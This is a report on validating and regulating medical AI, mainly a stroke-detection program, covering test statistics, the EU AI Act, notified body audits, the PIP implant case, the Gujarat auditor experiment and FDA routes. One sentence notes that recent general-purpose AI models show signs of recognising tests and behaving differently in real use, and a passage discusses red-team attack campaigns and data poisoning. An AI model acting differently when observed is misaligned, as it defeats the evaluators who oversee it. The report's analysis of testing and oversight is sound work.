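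Computers can simulate far more trials than any test range can run. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that cheap computing has eased the limits they described in 1993, but point out that the doubt then shifts to the simulator and to the method for judging whether each simulated answer was right. Running more simulations does not remove this doubt. If a simulator leaves out conditions that make up 1% of real missions, even 3 million runs without a failure could not show an overall failure rate below 1 in 100, because the system might fail every time in those conditions.

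Simulation is more convincing when engineers can check it against reality. Similarly, *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) considers sufficient testing of a complete system feasible where testers can automate the tests or have high confidence in a realistic simulation.

The remaining option is to require less reliability from the software. In 1993, guidelines for British nuclear power stations did not let assessors assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants that had to be very safe needed separate protection. A radiologist who reads every scan provides similar protection against the errors of a program that detects strokes. If the program misses 1 stroke in 10 and the radiologist misses 1 in 20, both will miss only 1 in 200 if their errors are independent. If both miss the same faint blockages, the figure could be as high as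 1 in 20.

Designers can also restrict the conditions in which a system is used. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes safety claims that hold only for a stated kind of data, group of users or type of task. Such a limit reduces the range of conditions that the trials must cover, although the 3/*p* rule still applies. It helps only if users respect it, and the FDA's 2022 letter about stroke software suggests that some do not.

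Engineers still disagree about how to use these numbers. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), Ashmore, of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues that measuring software reliability is useful and sometimes possible, but unlikely to be practical in every case. Littlewood and Strigini reject any universal limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. When the evidence can't show that a system meets its requirement, they would rather have society openly accept a less strict one, at least at first, than have engineers overstate the evidence.

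### What breaks the calculation

The 3/*p* rule assumes that trials are independent, that they resemble real use, and that somebody knows the right answers. Related trials are not independent. Ten scans of one patient, or ten passes over one parked tank, provide less information than ten separate cases. Kaur gives a standard, approximate correction, which divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the size of each group of related trials and *ρ* is the correlation within it. With groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, 3,000 trials provide about as much information as 880 independent ones.

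Test data may also differ from data in the field, which statisticians call distribution shift. A hospital may have older scanners or sicker patients than the study did, and a battlefield may have smoke that the test range lacked. A test with no failures puts no limit on the failure rate in the field unless the tester has reason to think that test and field conditions are alike. Kaur found that two widely used sets of harmful requests had little in common with about 9,000 ordinary questions from chatbot users, though those sets may be closer to what real attackers send.

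External validation, or testing on data from places or people not included in the development data, reveals some of these differences. Wiesbrock proposes describing the intended setting in advance, including how often each condition occurs and which conditions occur together, and then drawing test cases in those proportions. Errors in the description make the test cases less representative of that setting.

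Even a small doubt about a new setting can greatly increase the testing required. In another calculation by Zhao and colleagues, the self-driving car has completed its 69 million miles in one city and moves to a second. If the assessor is 99% confident that the second city is no more dangerous for the car, the car needs another 19 million miles without a death. At 80% confidence, it needs about 170 million. Recent general-purpose AI models are also harder to test because they show signs of recognising tests and may behave differently in real use.

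Experts can also disagree about the right answer. In the ContaCT study, according to Innolitics, an additional neuroradiologist gave an opinion when the others disagreed, and the majority view counted as the correct answer. But the majority can be wrong. Suppose that half the scans show a blockage, the experts mislabel 5% of all scans at random, and the program has a true sensitivity and specificity of 90%. The study will report a sensitivity of about 86%. If the program has learned to make the same mistakes as the experts, the study will instead overstate its accuracy.

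Rechecking only the cases where the program and the experts disagree inflates the program's measured accuracy, because every correction favours the program. FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* has an appendix on the problems with this practice, known as discrepant resolution. Establishing the correct answer can be even harder in military cases, since people may dispute whether someone was a lawful target long after the strike.

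An adversary can also make the failure rate measured in testing a poor predictor of failures in use. Unlike the weather, an enemy can look for a system's weaknesses and exploit them repeatedly. Once an enemy finds a camouflage pattern that fools the software, a failure that occurred once in 1,000 trials could occur in most attacks.

Testers can respond by hiring people to attack the system, but if an expert makes 100 attempts and adapts each one to the last, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. The campaign's value depends on how well the attackers can tell weak systems from sound ones. Suppose a team defeats 90% of weak systems and 10% of sound ones. If it fails to defeat a new system, the odds that the system is sound rise ninefold. If the team defeated 85% of sound systems instead of 10%, the same result would raise the odds by only half. Testers therefore need to test the team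 on systems with known weaknesses before they can interpret its failure to break a new one.

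## What the EU AI Act requires of a medical AI system

The AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to have good test results, show how it handled risks and data, keep records, and tell users what the system can't do. A stroke-alert program like ContaCT, if sold in Europe, would be high-risk because it is a medical device that must be assessed by a notified body. From 2 August 2028, it would have to meet Articles 9 to 15 and 17 of the Act as well as the MDR.

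The two laws overlap, and the MDCG, the group in which national device regulators coordinate, issued guidance on this jointly with the Act's board of national representatives (MDCG, 2025). The guidance, *MDCG 2025-6*, isn't binding, and the 2026 amendment has superseded its dates. Its premise is that device law addresses the risks of medical software but doesn't explicitly address those specific to AI. Makers can build the Act's documents and procedures into those they already have under the MDR, and the MDCG strongly encourages this.

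### Risks and data

Article 9 requires the maker to run a risk management system for the whole life of the product. The maker identifies foreseeable risks, reduces them, judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and repeats these steps as new information arrives. The MDR already requires this for health and safety, so a device maker would have considered missed blockages and late alerts anyway. The Act adds risks to fundamental rights, which for a stroke program mainly means discrimination, such as missing more strokes in women than in men. The maker must also consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups.

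Article 9 also requires the maker to test the system against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" fixed in advance, but the Act gives no numbers. Suppose a maker requires the whole 95% confidence interval for sensitivity to lie above 80%. ContaCT's interval in its American study, 81.2% to 92.5%, would pass. With a threshold of 85%, ContaCT would fail and StrokeSENS, at 85.3% to 93.5%, would narrowly pass. An assessor therefore has to judge the threshold as well as the result.

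Article 10 covers the data used to build and test the system. The Act distinguishes between training data, used to fit the model; validation data, used to tune it; and testing data, used to check it independently before sale. All three must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The maker must document where the scans came from, how experts labelled them, what biases they might contain and what it did about those biases.

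Article 10's data requirements are probably the Act's largest addition to device law. The MDR requires sound clinical data showing that the finished device works, but it is much less specific about the data used to develop the model. If all the training scans came from two hospitals with the same make of scanner, the maker would have to treat that as a gap under Article 10, even if the program did well in its clinical study.

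MDCG lists characteristics that the data should cover, including age, sex, ethnicity, location and medical condition. Neither the Act nor the guidance specifies how many patients from each group are enough, so a maker could include a group but test too few of its members to learn much. The European Commission is to issue general guidelines on Article 10, and MDCG plans to then work out how they apply to devices.

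Checking for bias can require sensitive data, such as patients' ethnicity, that privacy law tightly restricts. The European Union's 2026 amendment added Article 4a, which lets makers use such data to find and correct bias if synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data, not share it with other parties, and delete it when they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Lawmakers wanted makers to be able to start this work before the high-risk rules apply. A hospital may also use sensitive data to check whether a program works equally well for all its patients, but Article 4a doesn't oblige it to check.

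### Documents and logs

Article 11 requires technical documentation detailed enough for an assessor to judge whether the system complies. For the stroke program, the documentation would describe the software's design and the main choices behind it, the data, the computing resources used in training, and the test results. The MDR already requires a technical file, and the maker needs only one file for both laws. The Act mainly requires more detail about how the maker developed the model.

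The 2026 amendment lets small and medium-sized firms, and some slightly larger ones, give this information on a simplified form that notified bodies must accept. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), a plan to revise the device rules, small and medium-sized firms make up around 90% of the medical device industry. The simplified form could therefore become the usual way to document a medical AI system, so what the Commission leaves off it will matter a great deal.

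Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically throughout its life. A useful log for the stroke program would show when each scan arrived, what length of vessel the program measured, and whether and when it sent an alert. This would help an investigator find out what the program did with one patient's scan. MDCG contrasts this logging with traceability under the MDR, which relies on a unique identifier to follow a device through the supply chain. The identifier helps a regulator find the hospitals that use a faulty version.

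The Act, as published by the Council of the European Union, requires makers and hospitals to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. That may be long enough to investigate a single death but not to notice a gradual decline in sensitivity, because a hospital may see too few blockages in that time to measure it precisely. The logs also can't show whether an alert was correct, so somebody has to compare them with the radiologists' findings. The maker must keep the technical documentation for ten years. A hospital or maker that wants to study slow changes would do well to keep the logs for much longer than the minimum as well.

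### Instructions and human oversight

Article 13 requires instructions that let users interpret the output and use the system properly. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known limitations and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups of patients. The MDR already requires information about a device's purpose, operation and limitations, but the Act goes further on how users should interpret an AI system's output. To prevent the misunderstanding behind the FDA's 2022 letter, the instructions for a European stroke program would have to make clear that a scan without an alert may still show a blockage.

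Under Article 14, the maker must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, disregard its output, and intervene or stop it. The MDR has no separate oversight requirement, although it requires makers to reduce the risk of user error. MDCG accepts that oversight can be part of ordinary risk management, for example as a stop button. It also recognises that intervention can be dangerous, so a highly autonomous surgical robot should not let someone interrupt a critical part of an operation if that would leave the patient at risk.

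A stop button does little to make a stroke-detection program safer. A specialist can check the scan and dismiss a false alert, but the program sends no alert when it misses a blockage. The effective oversight is the radiologist's normal reading of every scan, which the hospital organises and the maker can only recommend.

The Act gives hospitals duties of their own, whereas the MDR mostly regulates makers and sellers. Under Article 26, a hospital must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. If the hospital controls the input data, it must make sure the data suit the intended purpose, which here means sending the program the right kind of scan. If the hospital has reason to think the program presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the maker or distributor and the authorities.

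### Accuracy, robustness and quality management

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the maker has to state the accuracy in the instructions. Like Article 9, it sets no minimum figure. Robustness means that the system copes with errors and faults. If a stroke program sends no alert because the patient moved during the scan or the network dropped part of it, the failure looks like a normal result. A message that the program could not read the scan would be safer.

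The MDR also requires reliable software and protection against unauthorised access. The AI Act adds a requirement to protect against attacks specific to AI, such as data poisoning, in which someone tampers with the training data to make the model learn the wrong thing. The 2026 amendment gives products that meet another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, an easier way to meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. MDCG notes that the Cyber Resilience Act does not cover medical devices, so their makers cannot use this option.

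Makers can collect some of the evidence for both laws in a single study, because MDCG treats a clinical investigation under the MDR as real-world testing under the AI Act. In addition to collecting clinical results, the maker must validate the system's transparency, human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity, and verify that it does not infringe fundamental rights.

Article 17 requires a quality management system, the written procedures a company uses to make sure all this happens. It has thirteen elements, including testing before, during and after development, data management, incident reporting, and a statement of which managers and staff are responsible for what. The MDR already requires such a system, and the maker can add the new elements to it. Most of the additions concern data, record-keeping and oversight. Monitoring after sale must also cover relevant interactions with other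 AI systems, for example if the stroke program and a second program both change the order in which radiologists read scans. A small company can have simpler procedures than a large one, but its product must be just as safe.

### Harmonised standards and ISO/IEC 42001

Phrases such as "sufficiently representative" leave much to the assessor's judgement. EU product law normally addresses this with harmonised standards. The European Commission asks the European standards organisations to turn the legal requirements into technical ones. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the Official Journal, authorities presume that a product following it meets the requirements the standard covers, though they can still show that the product falls short. A maker may comply another way, but Article 17 then requires it to document its method.

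A joint committee of the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC is writing the standards for the AI Act, including one on data and bias. Its draft standard on quality management, prEN 18286, went out for public comment in October 2025. The standards are late, and in the July 2026 amendment lawmakers gave this delay and the slow creation of national authorities as their main reasons for postponing the high-risk rules.

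The delay matters more for data than for paperwork. A company can rewrite a procedure in weeks, but it may need years to collect and label scans from enough hospitals. If it plans to start selling a program in late 2028, it has to obtain the scans well before then. If the standard then requires more scans from older scanners or young patients than the company expected, it may have to start collecting again. The Commission can fill gaps in the standards with common specifications, technical rules that it adopts itself.

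The amendment also requires the Commission to request standards that help makers comply with both the Act and product law. These would be useful to device makers, but they are supposed to build on the published standards for each law, so they will probably be published last.

Some companies hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Such a certificate does not prove compliance with the Act. Following a standard creates a legal presumption of compliance only if the Commission has cited that standard in the Official Journal for that purpose.

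An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor checks whether a company has a system for setting and pursuing its own objectives for AI, whereas the Act is about whether a particular product protects patients' health, safety and rights. The auditor could find the company's procedures in good order without establishing how many strokes the program misses. The certificate may still help with parts of Article 17, since a company that already tracks its data and assigns responsibility for its models has less to add.

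### The new timetable

Under the original Act, most high-risk rules would have applied from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. The amendment delays the first group by 16 months and the second by a year.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidelines on combining the Act's duties with those under product law |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify which duplicated duties it will limit |
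| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidance on monitoring after sale |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules start to apply to Annex III systems |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules start to apply to AI in regulated products, including medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems already on the market and intended for public authorities |

Article 113, which sets the dates when the Act's requirements apply, has no rule for software that falls into both groups, such as a medical device that ranks emergency patients. The later date seems to fit better with the software's single assessment under device law, but a cautious manufacturer would prepare for the earlier one.

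The Act will apply to models already on sale by the deadline only if their design changes significantly afterwards. MDCG had read "placing on the market" in the original rule as referring to each individual product, so every copy sold after the deadline would have had to comply. The European Union's amendment applies the rule to each type and model instead. If the company lawfully sells one copy of its stroke program before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling that model without extra certification under the Act, as long as the design doesn't change significantly.

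This spares hospitals from losing software they rely on, which the MDR still covers. But it rewards companies that put a model on the market just before the deadline and then leave it alone. A maker might put off a worthwhile improvement, such as retraining on a wider range of patients, because a significant change would make the system subject to the whole Act. The only fixed end date is 2 August 2030, for systems intended for public authorities. Article 111 does not specify whether public hospitals count as public authorities, which could determine how long much of Europe's older medical AI remains outside the Act.

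The amendment also lets the Commission remove duplication between the Act and product law. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must adopt delegated acts, which are detailed rules made under powers in the main law, to limit some of the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 for specific products. It may limit a requirement only where product law protects people at least as well, and only if the Act's overall level of protection does not fall. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have three months to object and can extend that to six. If the Commission adopts the acts at the deadline and the review takes the full six months, makers will know the final rules only six months before they apply.

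For medical devices, it seems reasonable to limit the AI Act's rules on quality management and much of risk management. Limiting its rules on training data, logs or human oversight would be harder to justify, because the MDR has no close equivalent.

### Section A or Section B?

All of this assumes that medical devices stay in Section A of the Act's Annex I, the list of product laws that apply alongside the Act. The Commission's proposal of 16 December 2025 would move them to Section B, where the high-risk requirements take effect only once lawmakers write equivalent rules into the product law. Until then, a stroke program would only have to meet the MDR.

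The July 2026 amendment moved machinery but not medical devices. To prevent a gap, lawmakers required the Commission to write the Act's main high-risk requirements into the machinery rules, and the new rules must apply by 2 August 2028. If medical devices were moved too, the consequences would depend heavily on whether the law included a similar duty and deadline.

The dispute then moved to the revision of the device rules. On 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's health committee voted on its version. The committee largely kept the Commission's proposal, according to *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's TÜV testing companies, warned the same day that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients.

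Health ministers from the member states reached their own agreement on 8 December, as reported in Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg Welcomes Agreement on Medical Device Regulations at EPSCO* (2026). TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte*, a statement on the ministers' position, welcomed some progress but again warned that fewer independent checks could leave safety gaps. Neither the committee's vote nor the ministers' agreement changes the law. Parliament and the Council still have to adopt a common text, and until one takes effect, devices remain in Section A.

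MedTech Europe, the trade association for device makers, favours the move, which would save its members the cost of meeting a second set of requirements. Opponents include Health Action International, a non-profit that campaigns on access to medicines, and the German Medical Association. Doctors have a professional interest as well as a concern for patients, because they have to work with the software and may be blamed when it is wrong. TÜV companies earn money from testing and certification, so they would lose business if the law required fewer checks.

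The best argument for the move is that one law is easier to follow than two. Device makers already need risk management, quality management and clinical evidence, and two sets of definitions and guidance create extra work even where the requirements match. The Commission found that the device rules had improved safety and transparency, but at "high and often disproportionate compliance costs". It warned that heavy requirements could lead makers, especially small ones, to withdraw products or launch them late, which would also harm patients.

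That finding supports the move less strongly than it appears to, because it concerns the cost of the device rules, and the AI Act's high-risk requirements have not yet applied to any device. It could justify simplifying the MDR, or being careful about adding to it, but it can't show that rules on training data or logging cost more than they are worth.

The opponents can cite the official texts. MDCG wrote in 2025 that the MDR does not explicitly address risks specific to AI. In the July 2026 amendment, lawmakers said that the Act complements product law "without duplicating" it, though they accepted that some requirements might overlap. The power to limit those requirements one by one addresses the overlap. Moving devices to Section B would also remove the requirements that have no equivalent in device law, unless lawmakers wrote them back in. On the present evidence, this narrower power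 is the better remedy, and the Commission has until August 2027 to show how much of the overlap it can remove.

A company starting work on a stroke program now doesn't know whether Article 10 will ever apply to it directly. Documenting where its scans came from would take fairly little work at the start, but could be impossible in 2028 if the hospitals that supplied them have deleted their records.

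## How notified bodies audit medical AI

Once a company has documented its scans and tested its stroke program, it has to persuade a notified body to certify the program. The notified body checks the company's procedures and reads its evidence, but relies mostly on tests the company ran itself.

### From contract to CE mark

Under the MDR, the company can choose any notified body designated for its type of device, but can apply to only one at a time. It must disclose any earlier application that it withdrew or that another body refused. The two sides then sign a contract, and the notified body puts together a team.

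Auditors visit the company to examine its quality management system. They typically take a written procedure and look for proof that staff followed it. If the procedure requires two neuroradiologists to label every scan, an auditor might pick a few scans and ask who labelled them, what their qualifications were, and how the company settled their disagreements.

Other specialists read the technical file and the clinical evaluation, in which the manufacturer uses clinical data to argue that the device is safe and works as intended. They read the whole file for a class III device, but only a sample of files for class IIa and most class IIb devices. A company with several similar programs may therefore get its certificate after the notified body has examined only one of them. The notified body examines the others in later years.

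The reviewers then send questions. They might ask why the study included only 10 stroke patients under 45, or why the company set its threshold for sensitivity at 80%. The company can explain, reanalyse its data or run another test, and this may take several rounds. People who took no part in the assessment make the final decision, and they can attach conditions, such as a further study after launch. If they approve the product, the company signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE marking on it, next to the notified body's four-digit number.

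The notified body must audit the company again at least once a year and make an unannounced visit at least once every five years. Certificates expire after five years. Taylor (2026), in *Notified bodies propose changes to Commission plan for risk-adaptive device surveillance*, reported that the Commission wants to abolish that limit and have notified bodies carry out periodic reviews in proportion to risk. Renewal is a chance to re-examine the evidence, so if it is abolished, continued scrutiny will depend heavily on how thorough the periodic reviews are.

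### What auditors ask and what they rarely test

Team-NB and IG-NB, the European and German associations of notified bodies, published a voluntary list of about 190 questions about AI in their joint paper *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices* (2024). Most of the questions begin "Does the manufacturer". The associations set requirements for processes rather than products because they think only a sound process can make an AI device safe.

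Some of the questions are searching. The associations want to know:

- how the maker made sure that no test data had leaked into training
- whether it looked at the cases its model got most wrong
- why it did not use a simpler model that people could interpret more easily
- whether it studied if users check the results or trust them blindly
- whether it can reproduce its own test results

A company that had never thought about these questions would struggle to answer them, and a reviewer who knows the subject could learn a lot from the replies.

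But none of the questions on the associations' list has the auditor run the model on data the auditor supplied. The associations also set no minimum sensitivity or sample size, and instead ask whether the maker justified its own. This suggests that testing the model independently is not a normal part of the work. Notified bodies may still run such tests, since the associations wrote the list to help makers prepare their applications.

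An auditor could rerun the model on the maker's own test scans, which would expose invented results, calculation errors or a mix-up between versions. To find out whether those scans were too easy or came from too few hospitals, the auditor would need to test the model on reliably labelled scans the maker had never seen, and those are expensive to collect. The MDR already requires notified bodies to carry out adequate physical or laboratory tests or to have the maker do so, and it is cheaper to have the maker do them.

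The AI Act's rules for medical devices, which apply from August 2028, go further. A notified body can access the training, validation and testing data where it needs them. If it is not satisfied with the maker's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself. As a last resort, it can also demand access to the trained model.

The Commission's draft of the Digital Omnibus would have removed this power for medical devices and other regulated products. BSI (2026), a large notified body, objected that bias and gaps in the data might then go undetected. BSI would earn money from the extra work, but its objection was sound. The law that the European Union adopted in July 2026 keeps the power. Whether notified bodies use it will depend on what "not satisfied" comes to mean in practice, since a reviewer who only reads the maker's report may have little reason to be dissatisfied.

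Team-NB and IG-NB, which represent notified bodies, do not consider a device certifiable if its model keeps learning in use, unless the maker ensures that it stays within the limits of the original validation. Their December 2024 list leaves out the AI Act's specific requirements, and they promised a full revision. According to Team-NB (2026), that version was still active on 30 June 2026.

### The PIP breast implants

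The best-known failure of a notified body involved silicone breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). PIP's certificate covered implants filled with medical-grade gel, but for years the company filled most of them with a cheaper industrial gel. French inspectors discovered this in March 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then about 300,000 women around the world had PIP implants.

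PIP's notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company. It visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always announcing its visits in advance. Staff hid the industrial gel before the auditors arrived. According to a 2017 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, TÜV Rheinland never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined in that period. A German patient who sued argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved gel.

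A French court convicted PIP's founder of fraud in 2013, and TÜV Rheinland has always maintained that it was a victim of the deception. These facts do not show that TÜV Rheinland went easy on PIP to keep a client. The case is stronger evidence of a weakness in the audit method. An auditor who comes on a date the company knows and reads documents prepared for the audit will probably not catch a company that lies. The MDR therefore made unannounced audits compulsory, in which the notified body must normally test samples of the product or from the production line.

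Software has no production line, so auditors need to adapt this rule. A company could certify one model and ship another, or quietly remove difficult scans from its test set. On an unannounced visit, an auditor could compare the files running in a hospital with the certified version and ask the company to repeat its main test on the spot. Both checks take little effort, but neither would uncover an honest mistake in choosing the scans, which is probably the more common problem.

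### Designation and the Digital Omnibus

To become a notified body, a company must apply to a national authority. The authority and experts from the Commission and other member states examine the company's independence, staff and procedures. The designation lists the kinds of device the body may assess. The authority inspects the body every year and can restrict or withdraw the designation.

The AI Act requires a separate designation, which the Digital Omnibus is meant to make easier to get. An organisation can submit one application and undergo one assessment for both laws, and one AI designation then covers every product law for which the organisation is designated. But organisations can use the joint procedure only where the product law provides for it. When this condition was still a draft, BSI pointed out that the MDR refers only to its own assessment activities. Lawmakers may therefore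 have to change the MDR before medical notified bodies can use the joint procedure.

The amendment also added a list of codes that define what each notified body may assess. One set covers product laws, another biometric systems, and a third the technology. To certify the stroke program, an organisation would need the codes for medical devices and for machine learning on images and video. Generative AI has its own code, and "agentic" AI falls under one for emerging technologies. The new codes are an improvement on a general designation for software. According to BVMed's *Simplification* (2025), a position paper from a German industry association, almost all MDR notified bodies already hold the software codes, so those codes do little to help a maker identify which bodies understand neural networks.

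For 18 months from 27 July 2026, existing notified bodies may assess high-risk AI in the products they already cover without waiting for designation under the AI Act. They may do so only if the authority checked their independence, impartiality, integrity and competence when it designated them under product law. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

BSI sees no difficulty with the first three conditions, since product law has similar ones. The competence condition is harder to apply because the authorities checked whether staff could assess medical devices, and most did so before the AI Act existed. Few bodies may qualify if the authorities read this condition strictly, but a loose reading doesn't guarantee much.

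The timing is also awkward because the 18 months end in January 2028, about six months before the AI Act's rules start to apply to medical devices. The interim power therefore helps companies that want an early assessment, but it will have expired by the time assessment becomes compulsory. A notified body that applies on the last day will have about six months to obtain its designation, and the amendment does not cover what happens to its clients if the authority takes longer.

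### Capacity, waiting times and costs

The most recent figures come from the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), a series of surveys for the Commission. On 28 February 2026 there were 53 notified bodies for medical products, 52 of them designated under the MDR and 19 under the IVDR. The MDR bodies had received 31,902 applications since their designation and refused 989, or about 3%. They had issued 12,036 certificates for quality systems and 6,203 for products, including renewals and changes.

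A refusal rate of 3% does not show that notified bodies are lenient, because some of the applications were still open, and a company can fix a problem during the questions or withdraw before it is refused. In the previous survey, the Austrian National Public Health Institute counted 113 refusals under the IVDR, the regulation for in vitro tests, and a single notified body accounted for 97 of them. That body may count refusals differently from the others, or it may be much stricter.

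The same survey, with data to the end of 2025, found the equivalent of 4,897 full-time staff working on assessments, roughly one for every three clients. Of these, 854 had relevant clinical expertise. The institute did not count AI specialists. Team-NB had already warned in October 2025 that a shortage of organisations able to review AI devices could hinder the AI Act (Taylor, 2025, *Notified bodies highlight issue that could ‘massively hinder’ AI regulation*). The postponement has since given notified bodies another year to hire staff.

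It is hard to find out how long certification takes. Only 17 of the 53 notified bodies told the Austrian National Public Health Institute that they had a monitoring system that could supply data on timelines, and only 16 reported having one for costs. In 2022 MedTech Europe put the average at 13 to 18 months, about twice as long as under the old rules. That figure comes from manufacturers, predates many of today's notified bodies and isn't specific to AI, so it is only a rough guide for a company planning a launch.

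Manufacturers cause some of the delay. Of the 52 MDR bodies, 48 said that clients ask to submit technical files later than agreed, and 44 of those said this affects at least a quarter of files. These answers are too uniform to dismiss, even though notified bodies have an interest in blaming their clients.

There is no reliable average for audit costs. Notified bodies must publish their standard fees, but the total depends on how many hours the reviewers spend and how many rounds of questions they need. A small company with an unusual AI product may therefore pay more than a large one with a familiar device, which matters because most clients are small or medium-sized firms.

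### When the maker pays the auditor

The company chooses and pays its notified body, so a strict body may lose business. The size of this effect is hard to measure because usually nobody knows what an honest audit would have found.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat avoided this problem. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator. Industrial plants there had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants around two cities to new rules for two years and left the rest under the existing ones.

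Under the new rules, the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could not choose. They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. The fee was 45,000 rupees in the first year, while plants under the old rules reported paying an average of about 24,000. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were closer to the engineers'.

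Under the old rules, the audits were close to worthless. Auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for soot and dust from boilers, but the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors were usually paid less than it cost to take the samples, so many probably did not take them all.

Across all pollutants, 29% of the readings under the old rules falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported higher pollution when the plant was not paying them. Six months after the last audits, emissions from plants under the new rules were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those under the old rules, and the worst polluters had made the largest cuts.

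This is strong evidence that the way auditors are hired and paid can corrupt their reports. Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so the experiment cannot show which of them caused the effect, although they found some non-experimental evidence that the bonus for accuracy helped. They also warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors.

Notified bodies differ from the Gujarat auditors in ways that should make them more honest. They have been scarce, so a strict one could usually find other clients, though 48 of the 52 MDR bodies now accept new clients and an unhappy company can look for another body. Most clients are small, and losing one would seldom hurt a large notified body. Certifying a dangerous device could also damage a body's reputation across Europe.

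Defenders of the system add that the law now guards against the conflict of interest. Authorities vet notified bodies before designating them and inspect them afterwards. Assessors' pay must not depend on their conclusions, and lead auditors should normally stop auditing the same company after three years. A company that applies to another notified body must disclose earlier refusals. Notified bodies must carry liability insurance, and injured patients can sue them.

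Gujarat had similar safeguards. The regulator certified auditors every two years, limited each team to 15 plants a year, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could strike off anyone who filed false reports. These rules did little as long as nobody repeated the measurements. The comparison is not exact, because the European rules come with much closer supervision, but Gujarat's case shows that strict rules on paper are not enough.

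Liability is a weak deterrent too. In the PIP case, the Court of Justice held that under the old rules a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits or examine devices, although it had to act on signs of a problem. The court left compensation to national law. The German patient lost her case, while a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021, eleven years after the fraud came to light. Suing would be even harder with AI, because a patient whose stroke the program missed may never learn that a program was involved.

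State supervision is the best of the three replies. Under the MDR, the authorities must review a sample of each notified body's assessments, which seems similar to the repeat measurements in Gujarat. But the reviewers work from the information the maker supplied, so they can check whether the notified body drew a reasonable conclusion from the file but cannot easily check whether the file was accurate.

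Random assignment would be hard to copy because a notified body needs the right expertise, and assigning applications at random could lengthen the wait. The new AI codes would at least show which bodies are eligible. Central payment is simpler, since makers could pay a standard fee into a common fund, but complicated products would need a different fee from simple ones.

Spot checks carry over best, because a diagnostic program, unlike a quality system, has an accuracy that someone else can re-measure. An authority could collect scans from hospitals that had no part in development, have experts label them, and run a random selection of certified stroke programs on them. Even 100 strokes would be enough to catch a serious problem. If a program with a claimed sensitivity of 90% found only 70 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would be about 60% to 78%. Duflo and colleagues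 argue that checks alone are a weak incentive while clients can still reward lenient auditors, so the authority would also have to use the results when deciding whether a notified body keeps its designation.

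## How the US and British regulators review medical AI

In the United States, the FDA's own staff review nearly all applications for medical AI. Authorised private reviewers handled only about 3% of AI device applications up to October 2023, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a consultancy's guide to the agency's records. A company pays the FDA a fee but can't apply to a more lenient agency instead, which removes the main conflict of interest in the European system. The US system still shares the other European problem, because FDA reviewers also decide mostly from tests the company ran itself.

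### Three routes to the American market

The strictest route is premarket approval, which the law requires for any new type of device unless the FDA puts it in a lower class. The maker has to prove, usually with clinical studies, that its device is safe and effective in its own right. PAPNET, a program that rechecked cervical smears for signs of cancer, took this route in 1995 and is generally considered the first AI device the FDA authorised.

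Most makers use a route called 510(k), after a section of the device statute. The maker names a product already on the market, the "predicate", and shows that its own is substantially equivalent. The two must have the same intended use, and any differences in technology must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. A new stroke program can use a different kind of algorithm from its predicate, as long as a reviewer would ask the same questions about both, such as how many strokes each misses.

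The third route, De Novo, is for new types of device that pose a low or moderate risk and have no predicate. Congress created it in 1997. At first a maker could ask for De Novo review only after filing a 510(k) application and failing, but a 2012 law let makers apply directly. The maker has to show that the basic rules for all devices, with special controls for the new type if necessary, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. If the FDA agrees, the product can go on sale and later products can cite it as a predicate. Any special controls then apply to every later product of that type.

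| Route | What the maker must show | Time allowed | Share of 691 AI devices, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Substantial equivalence to a predicate | Goal of 90 review days | 96.7% |
| De Novo | That controls can make a new type of device reasonably safe and effective | Goal of 150 review days | 2.9% |
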